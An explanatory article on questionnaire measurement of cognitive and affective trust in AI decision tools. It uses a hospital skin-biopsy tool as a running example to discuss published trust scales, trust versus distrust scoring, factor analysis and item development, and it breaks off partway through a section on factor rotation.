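# Measuring cognitive and affective trust in AI decision systems across user groups

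## Cognitive trust, affective trust and what a questionnaire can capture

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's attitude that an AI system will serve their goals when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires in which people rate, on a numbered scale, how well statements or pairs of opposite adjectives describe a system. Many researchers distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on judgements that the system is competent, reliable and understandable, from affective trust, which rests on feelings toward the system, such as comfort, warmth or a sense of being cared for. This distinction began in sociology, passed into management research and reached computing around 2000. Its meaning shifted along the way, so two studies that both report "affective trust" may have measured different things, which complicates comparisons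 between groups of people.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose a tool examines a photograph of a skin spot and advises whether a doctor should remove some tissue and test it for cancer (a biopsy). A hospital gives its younger and older patients a questionnaire to find out whether both groups trust the tool equally.

The hospital wants to measure trust, which is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. A patient with a suspicious spot is uncertain because she cannot tell whether it is cancer, and vulnerable because bad advice could leave her with a needless scar or a missed tumour. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, which depends on how often its advice is right and whether that holds for skin like hers. Reliance is what she does with the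 advice, such as booking the biopsy, skipping it or asking for a second opinion.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, add perceived trustworthiness, the qualities people believe a system has. The usual account is that this belief leads to trust and trust leads to reliance, but these links often fail. Some people report trusting a system and never use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they shifted their own judgements about as much after advice from either. In the clinic, a patient who gives the tool the lowest possible ratings may still have the biopsy, because she is more afraid of refusing or because her dermatologist insists. The hospital therefore cannot infer patients' trust from its biopsy rates. Nor can it infer the tool's accuracy from trust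 ratings, and high trust does harm if the tool misses tumours.

Some philosophers reject the phrase "trust in AI" because they think trust needs a partner capable of goodwill. On this view, a patient can rely on a biopsy tool as she relies on a chair, but she cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that whether people treat AI as something to trust is a separate, empirical question, and they cite participants who found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That reply is enough to justify measuring the attitude, but responses to affective statements remain hard to interpret. A patient who agrees that the tool "cares about patients" may have in mind the software, the company that sells it or the doctor holding the tablet, and her rating does not show which.

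### How trust came to have two parts

*Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) starts from the observation that people cannot work through every possible future before acting. Trust reduces the number of futures they have to consider, because people who trust live as if certain bad outcomes will not happen. On the cognitive side, people choose whom to trust for what they take to be "good reasons", then trust further than those reasons warrant. On the emotional side there is a bond, which is why betrayal produces outrage. Lewis and Weigert call trust cognitive when reasons predominate and emotional when feeling does. Trust without any feeling would be only a calculated risk, and without any reasons it would be blind faith.

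Some of their positions are hard to reconcile with measuring trust by questionnaire. They held that trust belongs to relationships rather than isolated minds, and they objected that scaling techniques reduce trust to its cognitive content. They also argued that reasons and feelings form a single experience, which an analyst can separate only in theory.

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, measured the two kinds of trust separately. He drew up 48 statements, had eleven scholars sort them against his definitions, kept the 20 they sorted unambiguously, and cut those to 11 after a trial run. Then 194 managers and professionals rated particular colleagues on them from 1 to 7. Six statements measure cognition-based trust and cover the colleague's professionalism, track record, careful work and standing with others.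 Five measure affect-based trust, which McAllister grounded in mutual care and concern. They cover whether the two people share ideas and feelings, whether the colleague would respond caringly to the respondent's problems, and whether both would feel a loss if one of them had to move on.

Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor applied the distinction to computers in 2000, with a scale for software that helps people make decisions. They counted perceived reliability, technical competence and understandability as cognitive, and faith and personal attachment as affective. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* (2020) lists all the statements, including McAllister's about a sense of loss, with "we would both feel" changed to "I would feel" because software would not feel the loss. Although the scale counts faith as affective, its faith statements are about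 believing the system's advice without being certain that it is correct, which is very close to the leap that Lewis and Weigert classed as cognitive. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, describes the affective components as the strongest indicators of trust, but notes that no full validation had yet appeared. Part of that strength may come from the faith statements, which nearly restate trust itself.

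In 2006 Sherrie Komiak and Izak Benbasat studied recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. They defined cognitive trust as a shopper's reasoned expectation that the agent has the qualities it needs, such as integrity, and emotional trust as feeling secure and comfortable about relying on it. Their definition of emotional trust replaced the bond with comfort.

Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley then reviewed the research on trust in AI in 2020. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) summarises this line of work as linking cognitive trust to reliability and transparency, and affective trust to tangibility (whether the system has a physical or visible presence) and humanlike features. These qualities of a system may raise trust, but they don't describe what the trust consists of. A researcher who borrows the list for a questionnaire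 can end up asking how humanlike the tool seems and labelling the answers affective trust.

For the biopsy tool, comfort is the most usable of these meanings, because a patient can feel at ease or uneasy with the tool after one appointment, whereas attachment would need regular contact. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 questionnaire studies, suggests that affective trust matters more for humanlike systems in constant use and cognitive trust matters more where the risk is high. Cognitive trust would therefore matter more for the biopsy tool, which is high-risk and neither humanlike nor in constant use. This is a hypothesis, however, and a hospital should not drop its comfort questions because of it.

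### Where benevolence and integrity belong

Benevolence is the belief that the other party means well towards the trusting person, and integrity is the belief that it keeps to principles that person accepts. Both terms come from a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, which treats them, along with ability, as judgements that precede trust. The model has no affective component, so later researchers had to decide whether to class the two beliefs under cognitive or affective trust.

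Researchers disagree about whether benevolence and integrity belong to cognitive or affective trust. Shang and colleagues point out that Kyung and Kwon (2022), who studied AI for preventive health, merged both into affective trust, while Shi, Gong and Gursoy (2021) put both under cognitive trust. Shang and colleagues are also inconsistent, listing integrity under cognitive trust in their introduction and under affective trust in their review of earlier work. They dropped their own adjective pair "Malicious–Benevolent" because it did not meet their rule that each pair must clearly belong to one component of trust.

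Invented ratings from two patients, each on a scale from 1 to 7, are enough to show the consequences.

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5 | 5 |
| Reliability | 5 | 5 |
| Benevolence | 6 | 4 |
| Integrity | 6 | 4 |
| Comfort | 3 | 4 |
| Warmth | 3 | 4 |
| Affective score, counting benevolence and integrity | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Affective score, comfort and warmth only | 3.0 | 4.0 |

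With the same answers, the older patient has more affective trust than the other patient on the broader score and less on the narrower one, because she thinks the tool means well but does not feel at ease with it. A hospital that used the broader score would conclude that older patients need no reassurance, which is wrong in her case.

Published age comparisons can have the same problem. One study in the review by Aquilino and colleagues found that older adults rated the competence, benevolence and integrity of tools for detecting fake reviews far higher than younger adults did. Whether that counts as an age gap in affective trust depends on whether benevolence and integrity are classed as affective. Another study in the review found that younger people trusted AI more.

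The best evidence on whether beliefs about benevolence and integrity are cognitive or affective comes from research on co-workers. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, gave 31 experts 64 statements from five trust questionnaires and asked them to mark each as cognitive, affective or other. Between 16 and 20 experts marked each of the five benevolence statements as cognitive. Most also marked the integrity statements as cognitive, except for one about liking the person's values, which 23 called affective. Only 43 per cent of the experts' marks on McAllister's affect-based statements were "affective", and only the statement about a sense of loss was clearly judged affective, by 25 experts. Wording also mattered, as 28 experts called "I think that this individual does not mislead me" cognitive,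 but 17 called a statement about keeping one's word affective when it opened with "I feel". Legood and colleagues conclude that what researchers call affect-based trust is mostly a judgement about the relationship.

These experts judged statements about colleagues, using definitions that the reviewers took from research on attitudes, so the result may not apply to patients and software. There is also evidence that affect-based scores add information that cognition-based scores miss. In *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (2024), high cognition-based trust could mostly substitute for affect-based trust when people said whether they would rely on someone, but not when they said whether they would confide in them.

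A belief about goodwill can still produce a feeling. In the survey experiment in *Probing the Links between Trustworthiness, Trust, and Emotion*, emotion mediated part of the effect of perceived goodwill on trust. The dissertation *Understanding affective trust in AI* fits this best, because it defines affective trust as comfort with an AI application and treats perceived benevolence as a separate belief that may produce that comfort. Benevolence was associated with greater comfort in 21 of 24 tests, after controlling for cognitive trust and familiarity. If the affective score had included benevolence, much of that result would have been true by construction. For the biopsy tool, it is therefore sensible to score benevolence and integrity on their own and reserve "affective" for statements about feelings. This gives readers the separate scores, which they could not recover from a combined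 score, and researchers can still combine them later.

### From ratings to an unobserved attitude

Nobody can see a patient's affective trust. The researcher sees ticks on a page and reasons backwards, on the assumption that some underlying attitude pushes the ticks up or down. Statisticians call the unseen quantity a factor and each statement an item, and they connect the two like this:

rating = intercept + loading × factor + error

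The intercept is the expected rating when the factor is zero. The loading is the number of points the rating rises for each unit of the factor. Trust has no natural unit, so researchers commonly set zero at the average person in the sample and one unit at one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average. The error covers everything else that affects the rating, including a misread word, a bad mood and rounding to a whole number.

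The item "I would feel at ease following this tool's advice", rated from 1 to 7, might have an intercept of 4.2 and a loading of 0.8. A patient whose affective trust is 1.5 units above average then has an expected rating of 4.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 5.4. If she ticks 5, her error is −0.4. Another patient, half a unit below average, has an expected rating of 3.8, but a nurse has just been kind to him and he also ticks 5, so his error is +1.2. Both patients give the same rating even though their affective trust differs by two units.

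Questionnaires use several items for each component of trust because unrelated errors on different items tend to cancel when the items are averaged. If the error on each item has a standard deviation of 1, the error of a five-item average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging does not remove errors shared by all the items. A patient who agrees with every statement out of politeness will look trusting whether the questionnaire has one item or five.

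The loadings come from how the items vary together. When the errors are unrelated, two items vary together only because the factor affects both, and their covariance, which measures this shared variation, equals the product of their loadings. Suppose three comfort items have covariances of 0.56 (A with B), 0.48 (A with C) and 0.42 (B with C). Then the square of A's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so A's loading is 0.8, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.6. The researcher can calculate all three without observing the attitude itself, but the calculation would be the same if the items reflected a fondness for gadgets instead.

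Interpreting any trust score therefore requires checking whether cognitive and affective trust are separate components, whether the score measures trust, and whether it means the same thing across user groups.

A patient's judgements and feelings may rise and fall so closely together that the hospital learns little more from two scores than from one. After correcting for unreliable measurement, Legood and colleagues estimated the correlation between cognitive and affective trust among co-workers at 0.69 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

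Everett and colleagues note that trust scales often mix statements about a system's qualities with statements about trusting it, so a high score may reflect a good opinion of the software more than a willingness to depend on it. A low score is also ambiguous, since some researchers treat distrust as more than the absence of trust.

Comparing trust between age groups requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the factor in the same way in every group. If older patients are more likely to agree with statements of any kind, the intercept of the "at ease" item might be 4.9 for them and 4.2 for younger patients. An older and a younger patient with the same affective trust would then differ by 0.7 points on that item on average, and the hospital would report an age gap in trust that does not exist.

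## Choosing an instrument for the system and the question

To compare its younger and older patients, the hospital can write its own questions or borrow a published questionnaire. Home-made questions are rarely checked, and most appear in only one study, so their answers can't be compared with earlier results. Borrowing is safer, but researchers designed most trust questionnaires for something other than a biopsy tool, and the statements they chose limit what the scores can show.

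Jian, Bisantz and colleagues derived the twelve statements of the Trust in Automation Scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). The scale appeared in a journal in 2000 and is now the questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), McGrath, Lack and colleagues cut it to three statements for studies that measure trust repeatedly. Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a scale for explainable AI systems, which give reasons for their outputs. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman made the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, originally for robots, from single words and short phrases. Komiak and Benbasat measured emotional trust in shopping agents with three statements.

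| Instrument | Length and response format | Sample items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 statements, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | "The system is deceptive"; "I am confident in the system" | One trust score, or separate trust and distrust scores |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 3 statements, same format | "I can trust the AI assistant" | One trust score |
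| Hoffman's scale for explainable AI | 8 statements, five levels of agreement | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable"; "I am wary of the tool" | One trust score, mostly about performance |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | 20 words or phrases in its second version, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very), with a "does not fit" option | "reliable"; "skilled"; "sincere"; "kind" | Reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent |
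| Komiak and Benbasat's emotional trust items | 3 statements, levels of agreement | "I feel comfortable about relying on this [agent] for my decision" | One score for feelings |

Only Komiak and Benbasat's three statements are entirely about feelings, and they appeared alongside separate statements about the agent's competence and integrity. A hospital that wants both a cognitive and an affective score therefore has to combine instruments or write new items, as Shang and colleagues did for their 27-item scale of adjective pairs.

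The Trust in Automation Scale cannot supply an affective score because Jian and colleagues grouped words about affection with words about reliability when they built it. Seven graduate students in linguistics and English first judged whether each of 138 words had to do with trust, and suggested others. Next, 120 people rated how closely each of the 96 remaining words related to trust or distrust, and 30 people rated the similarity of every pair among the 30 most relevant. Jian and colleagues then grouped the words that people judged similar and wrote one statement for each of the twelve groups. "Love" and "friendship" were in the same group as "honesty", "promise", "reliability" and "trustworthy", and the statement for that group is "The system is reliable".

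Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of human-robot interaction questionnaires hosted by George Mason University, found that the scale met 6 of their 13 criteria for sound development. They object that its developers never defined trust, may never have tested the finished statements, and seem to have taken the groups of words from the ratings of trust between people. The diagrams in the 1998 report support this last objection. "Love" and "friendship" sit next to "trustworthy" in the diagram for trust between people, but "love" sits between "assurance" and "confidence" in the diagram for machines.

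### One tool or AI in general

Jian and colleagues meant their scale to measure a feeling toward a type of automated system, rather than toward a particular machine that the raters had used. Later researchers often apply the scale to a specific product, but some keep the question broad. Aquilino and colleagues found that eight of their 45 studies asked about AI in general. One of these grouped smart speakers, virtual assistants and fitness trackers as smart technology.

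Vague questions are especially harmful when comparing groups. If a hospital asks patients about "AI in healthcare", younger patients may think of a chatbot they use every week, while older patients may think of a surgical robot they saw on the news. Their ratings would then describe different systems, and no later analysis could correct for this.

Naming the tool does not help patients who know nothing about it. Participants did a task with a system in 13 of the reviewed studies, read a scenario in nine, recalled past use in 14, and relied on their general idea of AI in the remaining nine. Recall works for products that people already use, but it leaves out everyone who has avoided them, who may be the people with the least trust. A scenario can be given to everybody, but it measures trust in a system that patients have only imagined. For the biopsy tool, the best time to measure trust is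 straight after the appointment at which patients receive its advice, before the laboratory result arrives and changes their minds.

### A passing state or a lasting disposition

A patient's trust rating may reflect how she feels about a particular AI tool today or about machines in general. Researchers call the general disposition "propensity to trust" and measure it with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". McGrath and colleagues presented such statements to 270 Americans, who then each read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. The system had performed well in half the stories and badly in the other half.

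For the medical app, average trust on the twelve-item scale was 4.66 after the good story and 2.66 after the bad one. People with a higher propensity to trust machines trusted the good app more (a correlation of 0.53), but their propensity was almost unrelated to their trust in the bad app (−0.09). These figures are rough because each condition had only 45 people, though the car and the phone assistant showed the same pattern. The pattern was less regular in a second study, where the stories varied the system's integrity instead of its performance. Propensity to trust other people mostly had no reliable relation to trust in the systems.

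If the biopsy tool works well, part of any age gap in trust may come from age differences in attitudes to machines. The hospital can check this by also asking the propensity questions. It should ask them before patients encounter the tool, because a frightening result could affect their answers.

Other scales measure situational trust, meaning trust in a system under particular circumstances. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) gave people both a situational scale and the Trust in Automation Scale after a short video of an AI system at work, and the situational scores correlated at 0.85 with the trust scores. This is unsurprising, since people who know a system from one video have little else to base a broader attitude on. The hospital could hope to distinguish situational trust from broader trust only among patients who have encountered the tool several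 times.

### One trust score, or trust and distrust

Five statements in the Trust in Automation Scale are negative about the system and seven are positive. Some researchers reverse the ratings for the five negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve ratings. Others calculate separate averages for trust and distrust.

Suppose one patient has never heard of the tool and averages 2 on the trust statements and 2 on the distrust statements. A second patient has seen it correctly tell her that one spot was harmless but miss a cancer in another, and she averages 4 on trust and 4.8 on distrust. Both get 3.67 on the combined score. The hospital should explain the tool to the first patient and ask the second what happened.

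Scharowski and colleagues base their theory for separate trust and distrust scores partly on the work of the management scholars Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies, who argued that trust rests on feelings such as hope and confidence, and distrust on feelings such as fear and cynicism, so a person can have much or little of both. Jian and colleagues had concluded that the two are opposites because ratings of trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95. They calculated that correlation across words, after averaging people's ratings of how closely each word related to trust and to distrust. It shows that English speakers use the words as opposites, but not whether one patient can feel both toward the same tool.

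To test the scale, Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,485 US residents online. Each watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, in which one system behaved well and the other failed. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the scale with "AI" in place of "system". The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a factor structure fixed in advance fits the ratings, to compare a single factor with separate trust and distrust factors.

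| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error of approximation (misfit, allowing for the model's complexity) | 0.157 | 0.103 | Below 0.06 |
| Standardised root mean square residual (typical gap between observed and predicted correlations) | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or less |
| Comparative fit index (improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated) | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or more |

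The one-factor structure missed all three standards. The two-factor structure met two of them and missed the third by a wide margin, so it is better but still not good.

The single-factor model predicted too low a correlation between the "deceptive" and "underhanded" statements, which mean nearly the same thing. Their standardised loadings were 0.59 and 0.48, which multiply to give a predicted correlation of 0.28. With a separate distrust factor, the loadings rose to 0.74 and 0.68, and the predicted correlation rose to 0.50.

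Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Even this figure overstates how closely the two are related among people judging one system, because it pools all the videos, and a failing system both lowers trust and raises distrust. Removing the differences between videos, using the published means and standard deviations, leaves a correlation of about −0.46. This is the relevant figure for the hospital, whose patients all encounter the same tool.

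However, negative wording alone can create a second factor. Some people give high ratings whatever the statement says, and others skim and miss that a statement is negative. Both habits push trust and distrust ratings up together, so the two sets of statements look less like opposites than they are. Researchers have found similar distortions in the factor structures of questionnaires about usability and website design. They cannot rule out this problem with the Trust in Automation Scale, because all its distrust statements are worded negatively and all its trust statements positively. The original form also lists all five distrust statements first.

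Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that theory independently supports separating trust from distrust. They also cite the emotions that participants reported after each video. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative emotions at 0.46 with distrust but −0.32 with trust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations in each pair should differ only in sign. But a habit of ticking high numbers would produce the same pattern, because it adds a positive amount to all four correlations. Adding 0.12, for instance, would turn correlations of 0.29 and −0.29 into 0.41 and −0.17. The emotion ratings therefore provide little evidence for one explanation over the other.

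McGrath and colleagues judged the scale more favorably, although they found the same two groups of items. They tested two versions of the two-factor structure on 270 new participants, and the better one fitted about as well as it had for Scharowski and colleagues. They did not compare it with a one-factor model. For their other analyses they averaged all twelve statements. This combined score was between 1.6 and 2.3 points higher when the system in the story was more competent or had more integrity, and it predicted whether people intended to follow the system's advice. They conclude that the scale is suitable for measuring trust in a range of AI systems, but acknowledge that reverse scoring may have produced the second factor.

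Part of their case is that Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as items vary together more closely, was 0.94 for the twelve statements. This is weak evidence that the statements measure a single attitude, because alpha also rises with the number of items. If items correlate at 0.7 among the trust items and among the distrust items, but only at 0.4 between the two sets, alpha is still 0.93. The experiments are better evidence. They show that a combined score can detect a worse system, but not that it can distinguish an uninformed patient from a suspicious one.

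Scoring trust and distrust separately can also make differences between conditions harder to detect, as results reported by Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* show. They analysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with autonomous agents in US Army simulations, and again found two factors. They then rescored one experiment in which 20 people used a target-recognition aid under four conditions. The combined score was clearly lower when people had to fill in the aid's missing reasoning themselves than when the aid inferred it from their input. With separate scores, the fall in trust was only borderline and distrust did not change reliably. Wright and colleagues stress that the gap between trust and distrust still changed significantly across conditions, but the combined score measures almost exactly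 that gap. Splitting the twelve items into separate averages of seven and five leaves more noise in each score, which matters in small samples.

When cleaning their data, they discarded questionnaires in which people gave the same number to at least three distrust statements and at least four trust statements. Many researchers do something similar. This removes careless answers, but it also removes people who really trust and distrust a machine equally, and separate trust and distrust scores exist largely to capture such people.

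The hospital should report the two averages separately, with the combined score beside them for comparison with older studies. It can test for a wording effect by adding two or three statements such as "I am not confident in the tool", which is negatively worded but expresses low trust rather than suspicion. If patients' answers to these correlate with their answers to the distrust statements, wording probably accounts for much of the second factor.

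### How often researchers measure affective trust

Measuring trust and distrust separately does not separate thoughts from feelings. The Trust in Automation Scale has items on wariness and suspicion, which are partly feelings, but none on comfort or ease. Most other questionnaires in use have the same gap. Aquilino and colleagues found that 43 of their 45 studies measured at least one cognitive attribute, while 24 measured an affective one (their table lists 23).

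Even that count uses a broad definition of "affective" that includes honesty, integrity, benevolence and fairness. Of the 23 entries in the table, one is care, one is affective trust itself, and almost all the rest are beliefs about the system's character. Four studies defined trust as partly affective but measured only cognitive attributes. None of the four studies of medical AI measured any affective attribute.

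Aquilino and colleagues think cognitive measures are appropriate for decision assistants because people treat these assistants as tools. They may be right, but the studies they reviewed cannot show that patients have no feelings about a diagnostic tool if the researchers did not ask. The review also leaves out conference papers, where much computing research appears, and anything published after 2023, so there may be more research on affective trust than it found.

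### Statements that suit a decision system

One reason for the gap is that many affective statements suit a conversation partner better than a tool. "AI is my close friend" makes sense to someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening. A patient whose mole a tool has just scanned, or an applicant whose loan a bank's system has scored, will probably tick 1, even if she would follow the system's advice without hesitation. The item lowers her affective score for a reason unrelated to trust. If nearly everybody ticks 1, the item cannot vary with the others or show which users feel more at ease.

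Statements about the respondent's own ease, such as "I feel comfortable about relying on this tool for my decision", adapt much better to a different system. Komiak and Benbasat's version with "secure" also works, but "content" is a poor fit for a patient waiting to hear whether she has cancer. All three statements assume that the respondent has a choice. A patient can refuse the biopsy, but a loan applicant usually cannot refuse the scoring, so the applicant's statement would have to be about feeling comfortable with the system assessing her application.

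The hospital can keep the Trust in Automation Scale's statements about reliability, dependability, confidence and trust. The statement about a "harmful or injurious outcome" fits a biopsy tool better than it fits most software, because a missed melanoma is an injury. "Deceptive" and "underhanded" imply intentions, so some patients will rate the company that sells the tool instead of the tool. Aquilino and colleagues advise similar caution with benevolence. "The system provides security" could refer to protection from cancer or protection of the patient's photographs.

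"I am familiar with the system" is the weakest item in every study. Scharowski and colleagues found a loading of 0.49, and McGrath and colleagues found that it never correlated above 0.39 with the rest of the scale, whereas the best items reached about 0.9. Wright and colleagues suggest rewording it or testing the scale without it. It can bias a comparison between age groups, because one group may have encountered the tool more often. The hospital can ask about familiarity but should leave the answer out of the trust score.

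Hoffman's statements suit a dermatologist who uses the tool daily better than a patient who has seen a single result, because only the dermatologist can judge whether the tool's outputs are predictable and whether it does better than a novice.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust instead lets people mark a word as not fitting the machine. If a third of patients do this for "sincere", the hospital learns that the word does not apply to the tool. Without that option, many of them would have ticked a low number, which the hospital would have mistaken for low trust. But the option leaves missing answers, and if younger patients use it more than older ones, the two groups' averages are based on different words.

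### Three statements or twelve

McGrath and colleagues wrote the short form because rating twelve statements after every task interrupts people too much. They chose items by how strongly each correlated with the rest of the scale and with the intention to use the system. The three items that most often ranked highest concern confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it.

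They then gave the long form to about half the participants in two new experiments, with 182 and 180 people, and the short form to the rest. In the first experiment, a phone-plan assistant that had given good advice averaged 5.22 on the short form, and one that had given bad advice averaged 2.66. On the long form, the averages were 5.05 and 3.45. Scores on the short form were also lower when the assistant lacked integrity, although none of its statements mentions integrity. The short form seems to measure an overall judgement, which any kind of lapse can lower.

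The short form had an alpha of 0.97, which suggests that its three statements nearly paraphrase each other. They measure overall trust consistently but leave out distrust and comfort. The short form would suit a hospital that wants to follow patients' trust across yearly skin checks. For a single comparison of age groups, the longer questionnaire is worth the extra minutes because the hospital will want to know why a gap exists. So far, McGrath and colleagues have tested the finished short form only on stories about phone plans, with participants in the United States.

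### What rewording costs

Every scale in the table needs some change before patients can use it, even if that only means replacing "the system" with "the skin tool". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of published studies alter the scales they borrow, and say that researchers rarely recheck the altered version. Even changing a noun can matter, because people judge technology differently depending on whether researchers call it an algorithm, a computer program or AI.

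Evidence gathered with a questionnaire's original wording applies less well once the items are reworded. Scharowski and colleagues tested statements about "the AI", and the short form that McGrath and colleagues tested refers to "the AI assistant". A hospital that writes "the skin tool" instead can expect similar results, but it cannot assume the same factor loadings and should be wary of comparing its average scores with published ones.

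Scharowski and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that a sample should ideally include twenty observations for every quantity estimated in a model. The two-factor model of the twelve statements has 25 such quantities, so retesting it would ideally take 500 patients, or 500 in each age group if the hospital wants to test the structure separately for younger and older people.

Replacing "system" with "tool" probably doesn't change what "reliable" means, but turning "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" into "The tool hides things from me" creates a new, untested item. The worst choice is to simplify the wording only for older patients, because the hospital could not tell whether a difference in scores came from trust or from wording. It should use one wording that both groups understand, keep the original seven-point scale and its end labels, and publish the full statements with the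 results.

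## Writing the items and testing for separate cognitive and affective factors

The hospital can write its own cognitive and affective items using a standard procedure. It would draft a pool of items, have experts and patients review it, pilot it on a small sample, look for factors in one large sample and test those factors in another. Shang and colleagues followed much of this procedure to build their 27 adjective pairs, and published enough detail for readers to check their numbers. Their study predates current AI models and its participants rated imagined assistants, so it is more useful as an example of the procedure than as a source of ready-made items.

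### Writing the pool

Researchers usually start from a written definition of each component and write at least twice as many items as they expect to keep. Shang and colleagues took 56 adjectives from five older models of trust, including those of McAllister and of Madsen and Gregor. They removed synonyms and gave each remaining word an opposite, which left 33 pairs, 20 meant to measure cognitive trust and 13 affective trust. Respondents mark one of five steps between opposites such as "Incompetent" and "Competent". This format avoids the bias that arises when people agree with statements out of politeness.

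An item pool built from old questionnaires also inherits their gaps. All 13 affective pairs, such as "Rude–Cordial" and "Ignoring–Caring", describe the assistant's character, and none covers how the respondent feels. Later analysis cannot detect comfort if no item in the pool measures it.

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, developed a 16-item scale for laypeople's trust in medical AI, using cancer prediction as their example. They drew on the literature, an online survey and focus groups, and had participants discuss short stories about AI in healthcare. Focus groups can raise worries that older questionnaires leave out. For the hospital, one such worry might be that the tool will replace the dermatologist.

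The hospital might write ten cognitive items, such as "The tool's advice is usually right", and ten affective ones, such as "I would feel at ease following this tool's advice". Each item should cover only one thing, because a patient who thinks the tool is accurate but cold has no clear way to answer "The tool is accurate and caring".

### Expert and patient review

Researchers commonly give experts the definitions, ask them to sort the items, and keep those that about 80 per cent of the experts place in the intended category. This rule is weak when there are few experts. If five experts guessed between "cognitive" and "affective", at least four would pick the intended category for 19 per cent of the items, so about four of the hospital's twenty items would pass by chance. With ten experts and a threshold of eight, about one would. Because the experts work from the researcher's definitions,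 their agreement shows that an item fits its definition, but not that patients read it that way.

In cognitive interviews, patients explain what they think each item means and how they arrived at their answer. Larasati and colleagues held these interviews with members of the public after revising their items with experts. The hospital should interview both older and younger patients, because their answers to an item can't be compared if one group thinks it is about the software and the other thinks it is about the clinic.

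Interviews can also lead researchers to write worse items. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, refined 14 initial items through 68 interviews with students and teachers at a high school. Many interviewees said that they checked AI answers against other sources, and the researchers favoured conditional statements such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Both an enthusiast and someone who does not trust these tools at all can agree with that, so the item measures what would raise a person's trust rather than how much trust she has. Lai and colleagues treat the three items of this kind as a separate component, "transparency-grounded trust", but the items may correlate only because they all open with the same words.

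### The pilot

A pilot with one or two hundred people shows which items confuse respondents, which they skip and which nearly everyone answers the same way. Researchers often run a factor analysis on the pilot data too, but correlations from so few people are imprecise. With 127 people, the size of Lai and colleagues' pilot, a true correlation of 0.5 will usually come out between 0.37 and 0.63. With 455 people, the size of their next sample, the range is 0.43 to 0.57. Lai and colleagues sensibly carried all 14 items forward instead of deleting any based on the pilot. Shang and colleagues report no pilot.

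### Deciding how many factors there are

In exploratory factor analysis (EFA), the researcher looks for factors in the correlations among the items instead of fixing them in advance. Researchers first use eigenvalues to decide how many factors there are. An eigenvalue measures how much of the items' total variation a factor accounts for, in units of one item. A factor with an eigenvalue of 3 accounts for as much variation as three items.

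An old rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single item does. But random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1, so this rule tends to keep too many factors. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates many sets of random ratings with the same number of people and items, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random data.

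Parallel analysis can miss a real factor when the factors are closely related, as cognitive and affective trust are. Suppose five cognitive and five affective items correlate at 0.6 within each set and at 0.45 across the sets. The two factors then correlate at 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75, and the second eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.45 = 1.15. Random ratings from 100 people have a second eigenvalue of about 1.35, so the hospital would usually conclude that there is one factor. With 2,000 people the random value drops to about 1.08, and the hospital would usually find both factors. A small study that finds a single trust factor is therefore poor evidence that patients' judgements and feelings are the same thing.

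Shang and colleagues recruited 200 crowdworkers in the United States and kept 151 after attention checks and other exclusions. Each read two short scenarios about an assistant, such as one that helps with a medical diagnosis or drives a taxi, and rated the assistant on all 33 pairs. The old rule and parallel analysis together suggested two factors.

### Rotation, loadings and discarded items

Once the number of factors is fixed, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations between items equally well. Researchers choose among them by rotating the factors to try to make each item load mainly on one. Orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotation lets them correlate, which suits trust better because a patient who thinks a tool is accurate is also likely to feel more comfortable with it.

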